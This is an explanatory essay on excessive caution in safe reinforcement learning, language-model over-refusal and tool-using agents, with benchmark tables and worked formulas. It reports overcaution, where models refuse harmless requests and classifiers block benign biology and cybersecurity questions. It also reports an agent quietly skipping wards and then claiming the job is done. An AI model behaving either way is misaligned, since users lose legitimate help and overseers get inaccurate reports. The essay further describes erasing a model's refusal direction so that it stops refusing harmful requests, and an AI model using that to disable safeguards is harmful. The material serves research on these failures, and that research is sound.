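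They also varied the weight on the model's uncertainty in a simple task where a cart has to swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted stretch of track. More pessimism kept the cart within its limit more reliably and lowered its reward only slightly. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one easy task and a method whose pessimism shrinks as data come in. It may not hold for a critic whose danger estimates stay inflated, or for a robot with no competent policy to fall back on.

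SOOPER also needs some tolerated risk. Costs are never negative, so if the limit were zero, the sum in its rule could never be below the limit. The prior would then act at every step, and the robot would never try anything else.

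## What caution costs in measured performance

Caution reduces an agent's reward and sometimes keeps it from completing tasks at all. This loss is justified if caution brings the agent's true cost down to the danger limit χ, but not if a bolder agent also meets the limit or does no more harm.

### Fewer failures for the same reward

In experiments from 2020 and 2021, Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that caution barely reduced performance. They used five simulated robot tasks. In two, a simple robot and a car each had to get through a maze, and failed once they had spent 25 steps inside traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block to a target, without toppling it in one task and without pushing it out of a marked area in the other. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The researchers trained each method four times per task, each time from a different random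 starting point (a seed).

The paper introducing Conservative Safety Critics compares the method with four others: a learner with no safety mechanism, the same learner with 10 points deducted for each failure, CPO, and an agent whose safety critic combined 20 networks. Conservative Safety Critics earned similar or higher average reward than all four and failed less often during training. CPO and the 20-network agent also got close to zero failures, but later, so the gain in safety came mostly from avoiding failures earlier in training.

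Caution may appear to reduce reward only slightly here because a failure ended the episode, so an agent that failed less often had more steps in which to earn reward. The results are also curves of average reward and failures, without success rates or timeouts, so readers could not tell if an agent froze in a few episodes and did well in the rest. The walking task is somewhat reassuring on this point because only fast walking earned a high reward. The robot could have avoided falls by never taking a step, since every method started from a controller that already kept it standing.

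When Bharadhwaj and colleagues made the limit χ stricter, failures fell in every task and reward grew more slowly. But the stricter limit might have slowed reward even with an accurate critic. Measuring the effect of overestimation would require comparing the same agent with and without inflation under the same limit. They tried three values of the inflation weight α, with almost identical results, but report no run with α = 0. The 20-network rival can't serve as that comparison, because it differs from their method in more than the inflation.

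### Two button tasks

Caution reduces performance much more in the success rates that Bethell and colleagues report. In two of their six tasks, a simulated car has to drive to the correct button and press it without touching hazards or wrong buttons. The second task has more hazards. An episode ends when the car presses the button or after 1,000 steps, and the cost limit is 5.

The researchers built every method on the same learner, trained each one five times, and tested it in ten deployment runs per task. The table gives averages over those runs. RCPO is an older method that subtracts the cost, scaled by a learned multiplier, from the reward.

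| Method | Button 1: success | Reward | Cost | Button 2: success | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 90% | 5.36 | 71.4 | 100% | 9.09 | 31.3 |
| PID-controlled multiplier | 0% | 0.07 | 0 | 0% | 0.07 | 0 |
| RCPO | 0% | −0.01 | 0 | 30% | −5.30 | 101.8 |
| CPO | 100% | 6.22 | 43.7 | 100% | 7.73 | 47.3 |
| Plain critic | 50% | 2.63 | 0 | 0% | 0.11 | 0 |
| Conservative critic | 70% | 3.96 | 7.9 | 80% | 6.33 | 14.1 |
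| Uncertain Safety Critic, no refinement | 100% | 7.65 | 22.2 | 100% | 9.59 | 24.0 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 100% | 6.41 | 15.9 | 100% | 8.51 | 13.6 |

The car is rewarded for getting closer to the button. With the PID-controlled multiplier, the method of Stooke and colleagues, it earned a reward of 0.07, which means it ended up hardly any closer than it began. It also touched nothing, and its cost was zero, although the limit allowed 5.

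The plain critic's results are harder to explain. Nobody had inflated its estimates, yet its car never succeeded on the second task, while the conservative critic's car succeeded in eight runs out of ten. If deliberate overestimation were the main cause of freezing, the plain critic's car should have done better. Lack of skill doesn't explain its failure either, because in training it had been pressing buttons on this task until about episode 1,000, when its successes levelled off.

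A method can have a low success rate without being cautious. RCPO failed in seven of its ten runs on the second task and had the highest cost of any method. The freezing depends on the task. On two other tasks, where the same car only had to reach a goal among hazards, all eight methods succeeded in every run.

Ten runs are too few to rank the better methods. A car that succeeds 80% of the time still has about an 11% chance of succeeding in all ten runs, so the conservative critic may be nearly as reliable as the Uncertain Safety Critic on the second task. Chance in the test runs can hardly explain a gap between 0% and 80%. But Bethell and colleagues don't say how many of the five trained cars took part in the ten runs. If only one did, a single bad training run could explain a 0% success rate.

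### Did the successful cars break the limit?

At face value, the Uncertain Safety Critic's costs of 15.9 and 13.6 are about three times the limit of 5. No method in the table both met the limit and succeeded every time.

However, the costs and the limit are probably in different units. In training, each contact with a hazard or wrong button added 0.2 to the cost, so a limit of 5 allowed 25 contacts. The deployment costs appear to count each contact as 1. On all four car tasks, every deployment cost is a multiple of 0.1, which is what averaging ten whole-number totals would give. Totals in steps of 0.2 would give averages in steps of 0.02. The size of the costs also suggests a difference in units. On the harder of the two goal tasks, the average cost across the eight methods was 5.3 in training and 28.3 in deployment, and dividing the deployment figure by five gives 5.7.

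If this is right, the Uncertain Safety Critic's true costs were about 3.2 and 2.7, well within the limit. The cars that never pressed a button were then clearly too cautious, because another policy completed the same task within the same limit. The version without the refinement step would also have met the limit, at 4.4 and 4.8. On these two tasks, the refinement step would therefore have lowered reward by more than a point for safety that the limit did not require.

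Suppose instead that the face values are correct. The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a car could stand still in most episodes and use the Uncertain Safety Critic's policy in the others. On the second task, it could use that policy in 5/13.6, or 37%, of episodes and still meet the limit. Few designers would want such a car, but it would complete 37% of its tasks, while the frozen cars completed none. The plain critic's car provides more direct evidence on the first task, where it pressed the button in five of ten runs without touching anything else.

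On the first task, the conservative critic scored 30 points lower on success than the Uncertain Safety Critic and had half the cost. On the second, it scored 20 points lower and had a slightly higher cost. Caution may therefore have improved safety on the first task but not the second, though the costs varied too much between runs to be sure. For example, the Uncertain Safety Critic's cost on the first task was 15.9, with a spread of 28.4.

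The results are steadier in training, where the Uncertain Safety Critic earned 16% more reward than the conservative critic on the first button task and 19% more on the second. Its safety cost was similar to the conservative critic's, at 6.0 against 5.6 on the first task and 6.3 against 6.5 on the second. The 40% reduction in violations that Bethell and colleagues report for the first task is relative to the learner with no safety mechanism.

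In another of their tasks, a simulated running robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Without a safety mechanism, the robot earned a reward of 9.2 and was speeding in about 70 of 500 steps. The Uncertain Safety Critic reduced speeding to 0.2 steps on average, but it also reduced the reward to 5.4. With RCPO, the robot earned 9.5 and was speeding in 0.8 steps. The cost limit was 0.1, which allows one speeding step in total over ten runs. Neither method met that limit, but RCPO came close without giving up any reward.

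### Driving tests with thousands of episodes

Li and colleagues ran far more tests, although on fewer trained agents. Their simulated car had 60 seconds to reach a goal in each of three traffic scenarios. They trained every method once per scenario and then tested it in 2,000 episodes with random starting conditions. The next table covers two scenarios. In the first, the car has to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway. In the second, it has to turn left at a T-junction without traffic lights and then change lanes. The figures for goals reached are the 2,000 episodes minus those with collisions, timeouts, driving off the road or serious rule violations.

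| Method | Overtaking: collisions | Timeouts | Goals reached | T-junction: collisions | Timeouts | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID-controlled multiplier | 331 | 0 | 1,570 | 195 | 0 | 1,711 |
| Ordinary learned multiplier | 194 | 2 | 1,802 | 55 | 0 | 1,919 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 186 | 1 | 1,806 | 36 | 17 | 1,947 |
| Optimistic exploration | 97 | 887 | 1,013 | 28 | 86 | 1,881 |
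| COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,897 | 21 | 5 | 1,974 |

The agent that timed out in 44% of its overtaking episodes used the optimistic exploration of McCarthy and colleagues, which is meant to prevent excessive caution. The timeouts did not make it safer. It collided 97 times and COX-Q 99 times, a difference well within chance, but COX-Q reached about 19 goals per collision and the optimistic agent about 10. At the T-junction, the optimistic agent had more timeouts than COX-Q and slightly more collisions. At an intersection, the third scenario, it had 12 timeouts and 18 collisions, while COX-Q had no timeouts and 12 collisions.

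Waiting may have failed to protect the car because of how other vehicles behave in the simulator. Li and colleagues explain that these vehicles change lanes instantly and without signalling, which makes some collisions very hard to avoid. A car that stays behind a slow vehicle is still exposed to these collisions.

These results don't establish that the waiting was excessive in the strict sense, because every method far exceeded the cost limit. Each unsafe event has a cost of 10 and the limit is 0.01, so, ignoring discounting, the limit allows one unsafe event in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had 103 in 2,000 overtaking episodes, about 50 times the allowed rate. It may be impossible to overtake within that limit. But the optimistic explorer's waiting didn't make it safer than COX-Q, which did no more harm and reached the goal almost twice as often.

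The 2,000 tests measure each trained car precisely, but they are weak evidence about the method that produced it. Suppose two equally good methods each produce a car that stalls in one training run out of four. If a researcher trains each method once, there is a 38% chance that only one of the two cars will stall. The optimistic explorer stalled to some extent in all three scenarios, so bad luck alone is a less likely explanation. Li and colleagues also had to modify this explorer because they found no settings that made the original version stable on these driving tasks.

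### When the estimate is too low

In Li and colleagues' navigation experiments, the critics initially underestimated danger rather than overestimating it. The experiments covered five tasks, including both button tasks, with ten seeds each. COX-Q's error later shrank to zero, while the methods it was compared with became too conservative or unstable.

COX-Q's exploration rule made little difference on these tasks, so Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, meaning that most steps have none, the main bottleneck is underestimated danger rather than exploration. On such tasks, a higher danger estimate would at first be an improvement.

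An early underestimate of danger could even lead to freezing later, if the violations it causes push λ so high that the agent stops moving. This would explain why the car froze more with the plain critic than with the conservative critic on the button tasks. But Bethell and colleagues do not report how λ changed during training, so this explanation is a guess.

The navigation results are further evidence that a car can press buttons within a limit like Bethell and colleagues'. If each contact adds 0.2 to the cost, their limit allows contact in 25 of 1,000 steps, or 2.5%. Li and colleagues allowed a total cost of 10 over 400 longer steps, which cover the same simulated time. At the standard cost of 1 per step in contact, that is also 2.5% of steps. COX-Q's cost settled below this limit on both button tasks, and it earned much more reward than its rivals. The rules of the two versions differ,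 however, since Li and colleagues' tasks also have moving obstacles.

### What else could explain the lost reward

None of these comparisons varies the danger estimate alone. In Bethell and colleagues' experiments, changing the critic also changes the data the agent collects and how λ evolves. In the driving tests, the optimistic explorer and COX-Q use the same kind of critic with the same built-in pessimism, so the comparison is designed to test exploration. Their danger estimates may still have differed, because the optimistic explorer had more unsafe events in training, which could have led its critic to rate overtaking as more dangerous. Li and colleagues instead attribute COX-Q's results to its rule for choosing exploratory actions that improve reward and cost together. The critics' errors on the driving tasks would help decide between these explanations, but the paper does not report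 them.

The multiplier can lower reward independently of the critic. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes tests of fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. On a task in which a car drives to a goal, even a multiplier of 0.3 cut the average return by more than a quarter. A stricter cost limit can also lower reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), methods with a learned multiplier could not reach a reasonable reward when the cost limit was 0 rather than the 25 used in earlier work. The paper attributes this to unstable training. Wagner and colleagues add that the amount of violation an agent needs to learn varies greatly between tasks, so the same limit can be harmless on one task and stall training on another.

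The effect of the PID-controlled multiplier depends heavily on the rest of the system. It produced the most cautious car in Bethell and colleagues' button tasks but the least cautious in Li and colleagues' driving tests, with no timeouts and the most collisions. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced the benchmark used in the button tasks, PID control reduced oscillation and kept agents out of strongly unsafe behaviour more often. The base learners, tasks and settings all differed, so the 0% success rates are weak evidence against PID control in general.

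The number of training updates also affects how cautious the policy becomes. Wu and colleagues' method originally made 20 updates for each step of experience, in tasks where the cost signal was frequent. Li and colleagues found that with sparse costs, this quickly made the policy too conservative, so they used one update per step and kept the formula that inflates the estimate the same.

A study by McCarthy and colleagues gives a rough idea of how a price divides between the limit and avoidable caution. An agent had to keep a building at a comfortable temperature through power cuts while drawing little electricity from the grid. The worst 5% of months had to average a cost of no more than 720:

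| Agent | Reward | Average cost in the worst 5% of months |
|---|---|---|
| Limits average cost only | −606 | 861 |
| Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic | −1,418 | 700 |
| The same with optimistic exploration | −1,299 | 703 |

The worst-case agent gave up 812 points of reward to meet the limit. Better exploration recovered 118 of them, about 15%, and the agent still met the limit. At least that part of the loss was therefore avoidable, though 118 points is no larger than the spread between the worst-case agent's own runs. The rest of the loss may be necessary to meet the limit. Both worst-case agents had the same pessimism built into their critics, so this result too is about exploration.

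### An experiment that would separate the causes

Inflating danger estimates can have the same effect as raising the multiplier, λ. Bethell and colleagues update λ from the measured cost, so if the critic doubled every estimate, training would eventually settle on half the λ and the same policy. Adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change which action scores best either. In their set-up, then, inflation can have a lasting effect of its own only if it is uneven or changes what the filter rejects.

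The freezing more likely came from the trained policy than from their filter. When the filter rejects an action, it compares small random variations of that action and picks the one with the lowest estimated danger. When the policy chooses to drive, this can slightly change the car's motion but will rarely stop it.

The closest existing experiment is by Wu and colleagues, who varied k, the number of standard deviations they add to the estimate, and compared the resulting estimate with the true cost. They warn that k alone cannot control the overestimate precisely, because it also depends on how much the critics disagree. In their method the inflated estimate also sets λ, so k affects the policy in two ways. Gao and colleagues added known constants to the cost and found that reward fell, which is probably the most direct evidence that inflation itself reduces reward. But they too let λ and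 the data change with the constants.

A cleaner experiment would first train a car on a button task without inflating its danger estimates, and record λ after every round. The researcher would then train new cars, adding a known amount to the danger estimates of harmless actions only. A simulator can identify these actions by replaying each one many times from the same state. Every car would learn from the same stored experience, so a car's caution could not reduce the data available to its critic. Half the cars would use the recorded values of λ, and the other half would update λ as usual.

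If success falls as the inflation grows, even with the recorded λ, the estimates themselves cause the drop. If it falls only when λ is free to change, the inflation does its damage through the multiplier. If neither happens, the researcher should let each car collect its own data again, and a drop in success would then mean that inflation does its harm by limiting exploration. It would also help to vary exploration separately, as Wendl and colleagues did by changing the bonus their agent earns for visiting uncertain places. The agent explored too little to extend the region it knew to be safe when the bonus was small, and wasted time exploring when it was large.

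Each condition would need many training runs, because whether a car drives or freezes may depend on the random seed. The results should also report costs separately for successful and unsuccessful episodes, as *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* does for safe and unsafe ones. Otherwise, a car that drives recklessly in half its episodes and stands still in the other half can have the same average cost as one that always drives carefully.

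A researcher can run a quicker check on cars that have already frozen by taking over the controls in the simulator and driving to the button along a safe route. The researcher then compares the critic's estimate at each step with the cost measured over many drives of the rest of the route. A high estimate may be correct given how poorly the car itself drives. But if the estimates are low and the car still doesn't move, the critic is not causing the freeze, and λ is the next thing to examine.

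## Language models that refuse harmless requests

A chat model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing every request, just as a simulated car can avoid every hazard by never moving. Real models refuse only some harmless requests, a behavior researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". The request is about stopping a running computer program, but it contains the word "kill", and its first five words seem to be about a snake.

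### How researchers measure over-refusal

A benchmark for over-refusal needs harmless prompts that look harmful, because almost any model will answer a question about pasta. It also needs prompts that really are harmful, or a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. That gives two error rates:

over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused / all harmless prompts
harmful compliance rate = harmful prompts answered / all harmful prompts

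XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones written as contrasts to them. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. It refused fewer when the researchers removed its default system prompt, the standing instructions to be safe.

OR-Bench, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), is much larger because language models wrote and checked the prompts. It has 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 that are difficult even for strong models, and 600 harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9, so there seemed to be a trade-off at the time between safety and avoiding over-refusal.

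That pattern has weakened. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03). With only 21 models, the true correlation could still be moderate in either direction, but it is very unlikely to be as strong as it was in 2024. So a model that refuses many harmless requests is not necessarily better at refusing harmful ones.

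Over-refusal also remains common in some newer kinds of model. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio input. Two of them, Qwen3-Omni and MiMo-V2-Omni, refused 48.8% and 45.4% of harmless queries, respectively.

Refusal rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare, partly because it isn't obvious what counts as a refusal. Another language model usually decides. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-level scale, from a direct answer to a reply that scolds the user and refuses even safe, related requests. Level 2 covers replies that leave out key details, or that decline the exact request but offer a useful alternative. A yes-or-no judge has to count such a reply as either a refusal or an answer.

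### Where current models stand

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, gives unusually exact figures. Anthropic tested each model on harmless and harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, both on its own through the API and with its claude.ai system prompt.

| Model | Harmless requests refused: API | claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely: API | claude.ai |
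|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

These rates are far lower than Llama 2's 38%, although the prompts are different and may be easier. There is still a trade-off, because in all four models the system prompt made the handling of harmful requests safer but also caused more needless refusals. For Fable 5.1, it raised the rate of safe responses to harmful requests by 4.86 percentage points and the rate of refusals of harmless requests by 0.34 points. If fewer than about one request in 15 is harmful, the needless refusals it adds outnumber the harmful answers it prevents. It may still be worthwhile, since a harmful answer is usually much worse than a needless refusal.

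Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card describes "low unjustified refusals" but gives its safety scores as changes from the previous model, so the actual rate is unclear.

Anthropic's figures also leave out a large source of caution, because the company ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in production. These are separate systems that check for dangerous material and can block the model from responding. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they triggered, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

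Outside testers triggered the classifiers more often. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the weaker model took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic has since loosened the classifiers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that blocks fell further with Fable 5.2, released in November. Compared with Fable 5.1, total blocks fell by about 55%, cybersecurity blocks by about 60%, and biology blocks by about 40%.

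These figures count all blocks, not just over-refusals. But Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, and if people sent similar requests to both models, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

False alarms can easily outnumber correct blocks when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about nine in ten blocks are false alarms.

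### Rewards that make refusal the safe choice

Training can teach a model to refuse whenever it is in doubt. Suppose a good answer to a harmless request earns B points, a harmful answer loses C and a needless refusal loses T. Refusing a harmful request scores zero. If the model puts the chance that a request is harmful at h, it does better on average by answering when

h < (B + T)/(B + T + C)

With B = 1, C = 49 and T = 0, the model should refuse any request it considers more than 2% likely to be harmful. If the graders check only for harm, B and T are both zero, which makes the cut-off zero as well. Answering can then only lose points, so any doubt about a request is a reason to refuse it.

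Training data can be one-sided in the same way. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on data that included examples of safe responses to harmful requests. A few hundred of these examples made the models substantially safer, but with too many, the models began to refuse harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

### Surface cues

One-sided training explains why a model refuses borderline requests, but not why it treats a question about killing a Python process as borderline. Suppose a filter adds one weight if a request contains the word "kill" and another if it mentions a person, and refuses if the total is above 0.5. Its training data contain harmful requests with both features, which should score 1, and everyday requests that mention a person but don't contain "kill", which should score 0. The only weights that fit are 1 for "kill"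 and 0 for a person. These weights classify all the training data correctly, but they also give a score of 1 to a request to explain how to kill a Python process, so the filter refuses it.

Large language models can use far more context than this filter, but there is evidence that they take similar shortcuts. Shi, Wang and colleagues found in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) that models paid too much attention to harmful-sounding words such as "kill". In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, many false alarms involved persuasion, political disagreement or socially sensitive topics. One small model, Llama-3-8B, refused to create a website because it would feature "debatable content".

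In *AOR-Bench*, every model's average over-refusal rate fell when the model received a written description of the background along with the sound.

Surface cues can also make a model too permissive. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same information about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen". If the danger lies in the information itself, at least one of those decisions was wrong.

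### The refusal signal inside the model

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues located a signal that controls refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then took the difference:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

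In tests on 13 open chat models, erasing the refusal direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones. This is strong evidence that the direction causes refusals, but it doesn't establish what activates the direction when a harmless prompt contains an alarming word. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) addresses that question by extending the refusal direction to a lexicon that covers the model's whole vocabulary.

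Training a language model to refuse harmful prompts can also make it refuse harmless prompts that resemble them, much as one collision can raise a safety critic's danger estimates for similar places. This can happen if both kinds of refusal depend on the same parameters, because a training step that makes one more likely then makes the other more likely too. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) studies this overlap by measuring how much of the training gradient from harmful prompts falls inside a "refusal subspace", a set of directions associated with refusal.

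### Training on look-alikes and rewarding answers

The toy filter improves if its training data also include harmless requests with the word "kill", such as the one about the Python process. If these are as common as each of the other two kinds of request, no pair of weights fits all three kinds exactly, and the squared error is smallest when each feature has a weight of one third. The filter then refuses harmful requests, which score two thirds, and answers both kinds of harmless request, which score one third.

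In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues applied this idea to a training set of about 262,000 examples, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of similar form. They report that the right mixture gave good protection without over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* also relies on contrasting harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes.

Developers can also change the reward. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* scores each response to a harmless prompt by averaging two scores, one from a reward model that favours helpful answers and one from a language model that discourages refusals. This raises both B and T in the formula for the cut-off.

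Shi and colleagues compared a model's next-word predictions with and without an instruction that stressed safety, then used the difference to identify and reduce its overreaction. The method required no retraining and cut refusals of harmless prompts by 20% on average, with almost no effect on safety.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI made a larger change with GPT-5 in 2025. Its earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues instead trained GPT-5 to produce "safe completions", which help as much as possible without giving dangerous detail. The model can answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest something else.

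During reinforcement learning, each response gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, because its safety score s is zero. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because its helpfulness score h is low. A refusal that offers useful alternatives gets more because h also includes credit for indirect help.

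The product can also favor a full answer even when the safety grader overestimates its danger. Suppose a full answer to a harmless question has h = 1, and a polite refusal with suggestions has h = 0.3 and s = 1. If the grader wrongly gives the full answer a safety score of 0.5, the answer still earns 0.5, while the refusal earns 0.3. Refusing earns more only if the grader scores the full answer's safety below 0.3.

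Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave safer responses to requests that could serve good or bad ends, and was about equally safe on other requests. Its safe responses were also more helpful than the other model's, by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones.

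So the experiment is better evidence that refusals became more useful than that needless refusals became rarer. A model can gain a point on a request labelled malicious just by replacing "I can't help" with safety advice. Some of those requests may have been legitimate, however, because the labelling system tended to classify ambiguous prompts as malicious.

A second test came closer to measuring over-refusal because its 620 prompts about biological risks included some that only looked dangerous. The safe-completion model was as safe as the other model and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Human reviewers also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's.

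A safe completion can still be too cautious. When asked the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld all the figures and offered a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template. That is sensible if the person might be building a weapon, but a licensed fireworks technician would not have an answer.

### How far the parallel with safety critics goes

Researchers have used the mathematics of safety critics to train language models. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained a language model to maximise the helpfulness score under a limit on the harm score. A multiplier λ sets the weight on harm, as it does for a robot with a danger limit. Yuan and colleagues likewise describe the method as casting safety as a cost with a Lagrangian constraint. The rest of the parallel between language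 models and robots is an inference from how the two kinds of system work, and an experiment could prove parts of it wrong.

A language model deciding whether to answer a request has very similar incentives to a robot that must either cross a room or time out. The cut-off for acting has almost the same form for both, and a small penalty for inaction makes both cautious. Safety scores also do not measure excessive caution in either agent.

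Both the language model and the linen robot also overestimate the danger of harmless things that resemble dangerous ones. The language model has an advantage because its training text contains many harmless uses of "kill", while the robot has to learn about empty corridors from its own trips.

Anthropic's classifiers resemble the robot's action filter. Fable 5 itself refused 0.59% of harmless test requests on claude.ai, while its classifiers kept it from answering almost all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. In a robot, this would be region avoidance caused by the filter, since the policy alone would have entered the region. The weaker model that takes over corresponds to a recovery policy. The user usually still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than one that leaves a robot stuck in a doorway.

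A refusal is usually a single judgement about a single request, whereas a safety critic forecasts danger over many steps, so its overestimates can build up and discounting can distort the result. Neither problem arises when a model decides whether to explain how to stop a Python process. The difference is less clear in long conversations. Anthropic tests its models with simulated users who reveal a deceptive purpose over several turns, and to avoid helping them, a model has to predict where the conversation is going.

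The supply of data is an even bigger difference. A robot that stays out of a corridor learns nothing more about it, but people keep sending prompts to a model that refuses them. The developer can read a refused prompt and decide that it was harmless without anyone taking a risk. Anthropic also sampled cybersecurity sessions from two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and found that Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5's. The 85% cut in biology blocks came only two months after Fable 5's release.

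This source of data can still shrink, because a biologist whose questions are always blocked may stop asking them. The remaining prompts will then make the problem look smaller than it is.

A sensor can record a robot's collision, but a developer rarely finds out whether a language model's answer helped someone cause harm. People or other models therefore have to judge the request or the answer against a written policy. Their judgments can show that a classifier is stricter than the policy, but not that the policy is stricter than the real danger requires.

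Virology is a hard case because whether a refusal is excessive can depend on who is asking. Anthropic still blocked the topic after loosening Fable 5's biology safeguards, even though most people who ask about it probably mean no harm. Suppose one in 10,000 anonymous users would misuse a certain answer, one in a million verified researchers would, and the developer will accept at most one in 100,000. Blocking the request is then correct for anonymous users, but blocking the same request from verified researchers is excessive. Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos, which is the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

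## Tool-using agents that stop harmless tasks

A language model becomes an agent when it can act through tools, which are programs it calls to fetch a web page, send an email or place an order. A chat model usually makes one decision about each request, while an agent may take dozens of actions to carry one out, and each action is another chance to mistake something harmless for something dangerous.

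### How false alarms add up

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to reorder linen for its wards. The job takes 50 steps, such as checking stock, comparing prices and placing orders. Every step is harmless, but each has a 2% chance of setting off a false alarm that ends the task. The alarm may come from the agent itself or from a separate system that screens its actions. If f is the chance of a wrongful stop at each step, n is the number of steps and the errors are independent,

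share of harmless tasks finished = (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

An over-refusal rate of 2% per step keeps the agent from finishing nearly two in three of these tasks, though the same rate would be respectable for a chat model. To finish 95% of them, the agent could raise a false alarm at only about one step in 1,000.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. If 2% of tasks trigger a false alarm at every step and the rest never do, the average rate per step is still 2%, but 98% of tasks finish. If half of all tasks have a 4% risk per step and the other half have none, 56% finish. Differences between tasks therefore raise the overall completion rate but concentrate the failures on certain users. An agent that stops at the word "exploit" might work well for a hospital but almost never for a security engineer.

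Retries help if false alarms are random. If the system checks each flagged step a second time and stops only when both checks raise an alarm, independent false alarms coincide on just 0.04% of steps, and 98% of tasks finish. A second check doesn't help when the same step triggers the same alarm again, and if half of the alarms repeat, only about 60% of tasks finish. The second check also lets more harmful actions through. If each check independently catches 90% of them, both checks would catch only 81%. Restarting the whole job up to twice would raise completion from 36% to 74%, but the agent might order the same linen several times.

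The agent can also ask the user instead of stopping. With a 2% false-alarm rate, it would ask about once per 50-step task, and every task could finish if the user always answered. If one question in five went unanswered and each unanswered question ended the task, 82% of tasks would finish. In a 500-step task, the agent would interrupt the user about ten times, and many users would probably start approving its requests without reading them.

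### Refusing, stopping, asking and doing less

A completion rate counts all unfinished tasks the same, although some do more damage than others. If the linen agent refuses at the start, the manager knows straight away and can place the orders by hand. If it stops midway, it may already have cancelled the old delivery without booking a new one, which leaves the hospital worse off than if the agent had refused.

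A task still counts as complete when the agent asks for needless permission, so completion rates don't reveal this kind of caution. The agent might ask a manager to confirm each of 12 orders that the manager has already authorised. But it would be reasonable to ask about an order ten times the usual size, so evaluators can't judge whether an agent is too cautious from the number of questions alone. They also need to know what the user had already approved.

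An agent can also do less than the user asked without saying so. Suppose a manager asks it to order linen for ten wards, and it skips two because their notes mention dangerous infections, then reports that the job is done. In a robot this would be region avoidance. Unreported omissions like this are probably the hardest kind of excessive caution to detect, because the agent reports success. An evaluator has to compare the orders the agent placed with the ones the manager wanted.

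### Tests that include harmless requests

*SwarmSafe-Delta* uses paired tasks that differ in a single fact, and scores completion as well as rule violations. Two papers from October 2026 also test both harmless and harmful requests, but they mostly record whether a model calls a tool at all, so they can detect a refusal at the start but not a task abandoned partway through.

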